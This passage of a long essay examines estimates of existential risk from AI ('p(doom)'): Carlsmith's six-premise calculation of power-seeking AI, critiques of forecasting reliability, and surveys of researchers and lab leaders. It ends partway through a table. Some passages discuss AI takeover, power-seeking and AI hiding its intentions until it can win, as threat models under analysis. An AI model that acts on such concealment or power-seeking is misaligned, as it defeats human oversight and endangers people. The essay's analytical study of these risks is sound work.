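The highest answer is seven and a half times the lowest, although Marta hasn't changed her mind. People can also appear to agree when they don't. Her colleague Piotr shares her views except that he thinks transformative AI would have a 45% chance of leading to catastrophe. His probability of extinction by 2100 is 12%, the same as Marta's probability of catastrophe by 2100. If they both say "12%", listeners won't be able to tell that he thinks the risk is three times as high as she does.

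Public figures' estimates have the same problem. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that Dario Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Hubinger's figure is similar, but it covers only the death of all humans within the next ten years. If he also thought one catastrophe in three would kill everybody, his 10% would imply at least a 30% chance of catastrophe within the decade.

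People in these communities have complained about p(doom) for years. In a LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) wrote that the term could refer to AI killing us within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200, and that people worried about AI should stop using it. Yudkowsky has also advised against it, according to the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Taboo P(doom)*, points out that some readers may take the number as the chance that disaster is already inevitable, which can't be higher than the chance that it will happen. The commenter traces a further confusion to Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, so someone could have a high p(doom) while expecting people to survive.

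Humanity could also lose its future without a sudden disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of institutions that change gradually until people have permanently lost any meaningful say. The total chance of an existential outcome is the chance of reaching it through a catastrophe plus the chance of reaching it without one. If Marta gave the gradual route 3% by 2100, and extinction were the only permanent harm she expected from a catastrophe, her total would be 7% instead of 4%. None of the answers in the table includes that 3%.

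Some people have two numbers even after settling on a definition. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 42.22% as the author's view of the arguments and 17.42% after taking everything else into account. Both the arguments and the author's method had changed since an earlier, lower estimate, but most of the increase came from the method, which had previously cut the result by more than a factor of ten.

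### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made one of the most careful attempts to show where such a number comes from. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

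| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
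| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit every premise. He warned readers not to take the number too seriously. Using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't see which premises had changed.

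Carlsmith also anticipated the argument that shared priors explain the high estimates. He wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways hard to correct. He tried to allow for this in his numbers but didn't say by how much. Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky all commented on earlier stages of the project, as did Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of Anthropic's founders. In November 2025 Carlsmith left for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

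### Does multiplying the steps make the answer too low?

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low, and partly blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will choose something near 50% for each step. With *n* steps, the answer will then tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith had also published a three-premise version that came to about 5%. Soares noticed that 5% lies between 1.6% and 12.5%, and worried that the structure of the argument had largely determined the result.

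Soares's remedy was to let the later probabilities become much more extreme. If the first few steps in a surprising story have already come true, they probably have a common cause that also makes the remaining steps more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that our institutions are competent. If they are, there is a 10% chance that someone releases a dangerous system and, separately, a 10% chance that nobody could contain one. If they are incompetent, both chances are 90%. Each failure is 50% likely overall, but the chance of both is 41%, not the 25% you would get by multiplying, because they tend to occur in the same futures. Carlsmith's formula allows for this, since every probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but he had to imagine those steps vividly enough to raise the later numbers.

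The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Soares made up an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone who cautiously gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put our chance of survival at only 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without one of those three things, so it is doubtful that it needs them all. He also thought that some arguments really do have many parts. For example, we should assign a very low probability to someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. In his view, the argument for catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that we fail. But he conceded that he had considered giving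 more weight to the connection between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power.

The number of steps seems to matter much less than the probabilities given to the premises. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with Carlsmith's six, whereas Carlsmith got 5% with the same six. They disagreed most about whether safe systems would be much harder to build (Carlsmith gave this 40% and Soares 90%) and whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to disempower everyone (40% and 95%). These two premises account for a fivefold difference. Carlsmith had specific reasons for his lower figures, though Soares might say that splitting up the argument also made him too timid about each premise. For example, Carlsmith expected serious accidents to provoke a strong reaction, whereas Soares thought the world would waste the warning, as he thought it had with the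 coronavirus pandemic.

The community had clearly taught people to put numbers on the argument, but others who tried the exercise also reached different numbers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that estimates from all the reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed by about six orders of magnitude.

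An estimate of 5% can seem too high or too low, depending on a person's starting assumptions. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that Carlsmith was in effect 95% confident that no such disaster would happen before 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Someone who thinks of AI as one more technology would probably find 5% too high.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

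Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these numbers. They don't object to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can provide one for a p(doom).

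Most risk estimates are based on past cases. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe, including the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows how likely we are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help much either. The blogger titotal says in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low figure, but that it would apply to present AI rather than the technology people are worried about.

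A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know enough physics to estimate how often a much larger one will hit and how large it would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say we have nothing comparable for technological progress and politics. Carlsmith's method of multiplying probabilities doesn't help, because someone still has to estimate each one.

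Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that being right about many other things is reason to trust a forecaster's p(doom) without an explanation. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that scoring rules barely detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. Saying 1% when the real chance is one in a million usually worsens the Brier score by only 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in forecasting scores. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. To be reasonably sure of telling which was better, we would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more harshly.

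The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project described by Harford and involving Tetlock, tries to get round the lack of feedback. AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. We will be able to check the forecasts for smaller disasters, and the results may help us judge the forecasts for larger ones. The forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Scientists estimate asteroid risk in a similar way, but the method may not work as well for AI. Large asteroids obey the same laws as small ones, whereas an AI system that hides its intentions until it can win might cause no small disasters first.

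Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. They suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Scoring rules could also push estimates up, because under the logarithmic score a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% too often loses very little. This incentive explains why a forecaster would avoid zero, but it can hardly explain estimates of 10% or more.

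A reader commenting on their essay raised a different problem. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so scientists can estimate the danger with and without an attempt to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of building them. If somebody says 10%, we usually don't know how much preventive effort they are assuming, and a convincing warning might itself lower the risk.

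### Deciding without a good estimate

Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, responded in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which doesn't require a credence to be based on similar past events. This objection is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that we can give probabilities to unique events and argue only that p(doom) estimates are badly supported.

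Policymakers can't avoid making some kind of estimate. A precaution that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if the disaster is more than 1% likely. An official who refuses to estimate the chance and doesn't buy the precaution is acting as though the chance were below 1%. Carlsmith similarly writes that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we make no forecast.

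Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the calculation doesn't help when serious people's estimates fall on both sides of 1%. They want governments to choose policies that would be useful across a range of estimates and worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Another reader objected under the essay that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and we should want policies that would still be adequate if the risk were high.

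Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the forecasts in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued, among other things, that they let us see who has been consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to record forecasts of what AI will be able to do in two years, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a good record on those forecasts would be only indirect evidence about extinction.

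Stating a number can also reveal a disagreement that words would hide. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that one person who claims to be optimistic may mean a risk below 1%, and another a risk below 20%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of how differently people interpret the same number, and say their own threshold for techno-optimism would be about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much they disagreed.

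### Saying "I don't know"

People in these circles sometimes have to give a number even when they don't feel they have one. When Open Philanthropy asked experts to review Carlsmith's report, it requested probabilities even for claims it admitted were imprecise, because it found rough figures more useful than words like "plausible" (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). The request is sensible for reviewers who have a view but would otherwise state it vaguely. But reviewers who don't know will also produce a number, and readers won't be able to tell which numbers reflect a view.

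Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that the risk was between 10% and 20%, and also that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Scribner quoted both remarks, but the percentage is much easier to put in a list than the caveat. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, likewise called any figure a wild guess, and said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* includes him in its table of scenarios at under 0.01%, a figure taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI.

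Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to state ignorance directly. He imagines that we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides don't, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, we might say 1/3, because a third of the sides we have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents what we don't know, which we can't see from the 1/3 alone.

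For AI risk, Lohn would ask an expert to divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the percentage for a catastrophe by the sum of the percentages for and against. An expert who chooses 25%, 75% and no ignorance has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one who chooses 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, although the second expert claims to know almost nothing about the danger. Two groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold could even give the same percentage to evidence for a catastrophe, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

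Lohn admits that these figures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had more practice with probabilities. But his method shows how easily a p(doom) can change when it rests on little evidence. If the second expert hears a good argument at dinner and moves just 0.1% from evidence against catastrophe to ignorance, her p(doom) rises from 25% to 33%. If most of her friends are worried about AI, she will hear more arguments that raise it than lower it, and a colleague who hears only the new figure won't know how small a shift produced it.

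## How high are AI practitioners' estimates, and how do they differ between groups?

The newest survey of AI researchers covers their views on policy rather than their probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. A researcher could favour that while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the result can't be converted into a p(doom). Two surveys from earlier in 2026 did collect probability estimates, one from a mixed panel of experts and the other from people who lead work on AI safety.

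### Two surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as people who build AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds.

In May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and 10% if it progresses so rapidly that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

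Even these experts' estimates for rapid progress are lower than some reported in newspapers. Their median was 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, whereas Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying by about 2036 at more than 10%.

The other survey covered people much closer to the two communities. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

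One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos by central figures, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The survey's author thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the event had selected for certain beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI, Anthropic and academic machine learning each have their own camps. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised the median, and inviting more academics would probably have lowered it.

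The question also combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, two outcomes that some respondents wanted to separate. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these imply an extinction risk of around 9%, so a journalist could accurately report either figure as Shlegeris's estimate of AI risk.

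### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked published machine-learning researchers nearly identical questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and was still preparing the 2024 results in October 2025. The 2023 survey was still the benchmark in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing, including articles about these surveys, so their answers are not an independent check on the researchers' answers.

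For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. In 2022 it had contacted authors from only two conferences and received 738 responses (17%). The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, about 21% of those contacted.

All three surveys asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every survey. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there.

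In 2023 AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the period. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives these results:

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
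|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median and a higher mean. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap between the means. The 2022 survey found the same medians for these two questions and a similar gap between the means. People apparently find a disaster more likely when the question describes how it could happen.

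The question with five outcomes produced a larger discrepancy. The mean answer for "extremely bad" was only 9%. It should have been at least as high as the answers in the table, because respondents had to assume that very advanced AI will exist, and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably discouraged very high answers. Grace and her co-authors accept that if small changes in wording can shift answers this much, even the average of thousands of answers may be a poor guide to the truth.

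Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers came to expect faster AI progress, but their estimates of the risk did not rise. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

### Why the mean is three times the median

A few high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 16.4%, nearly the same as the mean in the top row of the table. Without the researcher who answered 80%, the mean would be 9.3% and the median would still be 5%.

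Either figure can mislead if it appears alone. It is fair to say that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, but this omits that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. The average estimate is 16%, but most respondents gave a lower number. People who want to play the danger up or down can therefore cite whichever figure suits them without misquoting the survey.

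### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, so it could easily have attracted people who already worried about AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The rationalist and effective altruist communities may have influenced the questions, since Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the research and the acknowledgments list Carlsmith, MacAskill, Tallinn and Scott Alexander.

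AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the sample fairly convincingly. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Many respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't respond chose not to because of their opinions. That would be about 8 or 9 of every 100 researchers contacted. If all of them would have answered 0%, and everyone else would have answered like the people who replied, the true median would be close to the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5%.

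AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. This result matters most for the shared-prior thesis. These respondents had discussed the subject a few times at most, so it is unlikely that many of them had absorbed their estimates from LessWrong.

But such an answer may not mean much. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI changed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question came with examples of improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but one who has never thought about extinction might still write 5% to mean "probably not".

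Surveys by other groups cast some doubt on the 5% figure. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues sent the question with five outcomes to 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The 524 who took part gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed, but they could have done so whether their p(doom) was 1% or 30%.

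A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded that they are mostly not concerned about it. The survey was larger than AI Impacts' but had a response rate of only 4%. Low concern also doesn't imply a low probability estimate, since a researcher might think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is more useful for explaining why people disagree than for measuring the average estimate.

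### Safety researchers in 2021

Two surveys in 2021 went to people who worked on AI risk. In one, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied (38%). Both questions asked how likely it was that a particular cause would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. For too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

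These figures include outcomes that few people would call doom, because a future could be drastically less valuable than the best possible one and still have billions of people living pleasant lives. Some readers within the community still found the figures high. One, who kept a database of such estimates, commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results* that they were notably higher than his own estimate and those of Carlsmith and Toby Ord, although the questions were not really comparable.

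Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett got a higher response rate, with 75 of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance replying (56%). Their main question asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in various ways, such as a superintelligence seizing control, a war or deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was clearly rated the most likely. This is some evidence against the idea that everyone in the field had learned the same account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought one was.

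### What the leaders of AI companies have said

Company leaders' statements get far more attention than surveys, but the leaders quoted are not a representative sample of any group. Reporters quote those who say something striking, and each leader chooses which outcome to talk about.

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
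| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence threatens "the continued existence of humanity" | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Doom, not further defined | No number, but "non-zero" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | June 2011 | Badly designed AI causes human extinction within about a year of reaching human level | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
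| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's earlier estimate and Altman's remark as evidence that company leaders understand the danger. That seems fair, but Altman called AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence without saying how great, and someone who thought all such threats were tiny could say the same. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which they could do without agreeing on how large the risk is.

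Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, so counting both men's estimates may mean counting Hinton's twice. Legg said in a LessWrong questionnaire that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists LeCun at under 0.01%, despite his doubts about any such figure. The same list shows how estimates lose their meaning when people copy them. It follows a sentence about extinction and gives 46% for Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy. But in the breakdown of his views that Christiano published in 2023, 46% was the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%.

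We don't know whether leaders' public numbers are higher or lower than their private ones. Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, but Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September 2026, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which had about 24 million views within two days.

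### Staff inside the labs

Several safety researchers have published their own estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and considers that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

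Most lab employees don't work on safety, and no published survey seems to have asked those employees specifically for a probability. The nearest substitute is the industry group in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Its median was at least 5%, as was the academics'. But the group includes anyone in industry who had published at one of the six venues, whether or not they worked at an AI lab.

Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is useful testimony from outside the safety teams, but it is one person's impression, probably based mostly on the colleagues Coxon talked to. "Could" might also mean a chance of 1% or 50%.

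Many more employees signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, and said there was a "real risk" of progress outrunning our ability to understand or control the systems. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman. A later version has 1,386 names.

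So concern about losing control extends beyond safety teams. But the companies have several times as many employees as signed the statement, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it. Pachocki went further in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He again gave no numerical estimate.

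### Do estimates rise with closeness to the communities?

The table below lists the groups roughly in order of their ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, with the closest first.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security attendees (59) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| People working on long-term AI risk (44) | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
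| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |
| Published AI researchers (655) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Published AI researchers who had given the subject little thought | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | – |
| Lab staff outside safety teams | – | No survey | – | – |

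Estimates tend to be higher in groups with stronger ties to rationalism and effective altruism. The two groups with the strongest ties had medians of 25% and 30%, while most groups with weaker ties had medians of 10% or less. Many of the rows are hard to compare because the outcomes differ, but the Summit's question was very close to the one AI Impacts asked about the next 100 years. The Summit's median was five times as high, and its mean a little more than twice as high. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, whereas at least half of the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 5% or less.

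Some of that gap may be due to timing. The surveys were more than two years apart, and published researchers might give higher estimates now, after rapid progress in AI. But their median didn't change between 2022 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates would need to have become much more responsive to AI progress since then to close a fivefold gap.

Estimates varied about as much among Summit attendees as among the published researchers, with standard deviations of 24.2 and 22.2 percentage points. If the attendees had copied a number from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, we would expect their answers to cluster much more tightly. A common starting point could still have raised everyone's estimates without making them agree.

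Some people close to the rationalist and effective altruist communities give lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median probability of 4.75% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The question excluded disempowerment, which may explain much of the difference from the Summit estimates.

In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents. Rationalism and effective altruism are strongest in English-speaking countries and Europe, so their influence probably doesn't explain this difference.

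The gradient alone doesn't show what causes it. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but those researchers may have been worried before they gave it much thought. Similarly, the people at the Summit answered the survey after they had made careers in the field, so we can't tell what they would have said before they heard of effective altruism.

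## Do people become worried by joining the community, or join because they are worried?

People at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median risk estimate five times as high as published AI researchers did. Selection could explain this, if people who were already worried joined the community and others stayed away. Persuasion could too, if members arrived with ordinary views, studied the arguments and found them sound. Conformity could as well, if members adopted the views of the people around them, whether or not the arguments alone would have convinced them.

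How much weight the group's estimates deserve depends on which explanation is right. If people mostly joined because they were already worried, they may have formed their views separately, but the group's average mainly reflects who joined. If arguments in the community mostly persuaded them, their estimates are about as good as those arguments. If they mostly conformed to the views around them, the estimates of a hundred members may be little more informative than those of the few people they copied.

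We could tell the explanations apart by following people's estimates over time:

| Explanation | Estimate before joining | Estimate as a member | Estimate after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already high | Changes little | Changes little |
| Persuasion | Typical of outsiders | Rises as the person studies the arguments | Stays high unless the person meets better counterarguments |
| Conformity | Typical of outsiders, or higher | Moves towards the group's usual figure | Drifts towards the view of the person's new circle |

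Conformity can also lower an estimate. Someone who arrives at 90% and finds that most colleagues say 25% should gradually come down.

It is hard to say when a person joined. Gabe, the Harvard student who ended up at OpenAI, was given a book about existential risk before he had joined anything. If someone reads LessWrong at 16 and takes a job in AI safety at 24, a survey on their first day at work would make it look as if they had joined already worried, even if the forum had caused all of their worry.

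### A worried group in which nobody changed their mind

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,000 are worried about catastrophe. A fifth of the worried researchers go into safety work, but only 1% of the others do. That gives 200 worried safety researchers and 90 who aren't worried. About 69% of safety researchers are then worried, compared with 10% of the original 10,000, even though nobody has changed their mind.

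The effect on the average p(doom) is just as large. If every worried researcher says 30% and everyone else says 2%, the median is 2% among all 10,000 researchers and 30% among the 290 who work on safety. The mean is 4.8% for the whole group and about 21% for those who work on safety.

People who leave can widen the gap further. If half of the 90 unworried researchers get bored and go back to their old fields, 200 of the remaining 245 are worried, or 82%. A newcomer would then find that four in five colleagues think the danger is serious, and might conclude that studying the question closely makes people worried.

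These rates are invented, but Kestin and Soares found strong selection in the audience for their event at Harvard. Before Soares spoke, the attendees' mean estimate was about 50%, compared with 16% for the published researchers who answered nearly the same question from AI Impacts in 2023. The talk and discussion raised the audience's mean by about 6 points, much less than the initial 34-point gap.

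Some of that gap has other causes. People answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. But attendees who knew little about the arguments arrived with estimates about as high as those of attendees who knew a great deal, so earlier reading doesn't seem to explain why this audience was so worried. More likely, an event named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracted people who already found the title plausible.

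The same survey is weaker evidence about persuasion than its percentages suggest, because the groups were small. Nine of the 15 newcomers (60%) raised their estimates, and two of the 10 experts (20%) lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares also accept that people who had just heard a speaker argue that the risk was high may have felt some pressure to report a high estimate, although the poll was anonymous.

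### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the most direct attempt to connect worry with knowledge of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Roughly 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. ERA also funded the survey, and Field was a fellow there.

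Despite its title, the survey reports no p(doom) figures. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
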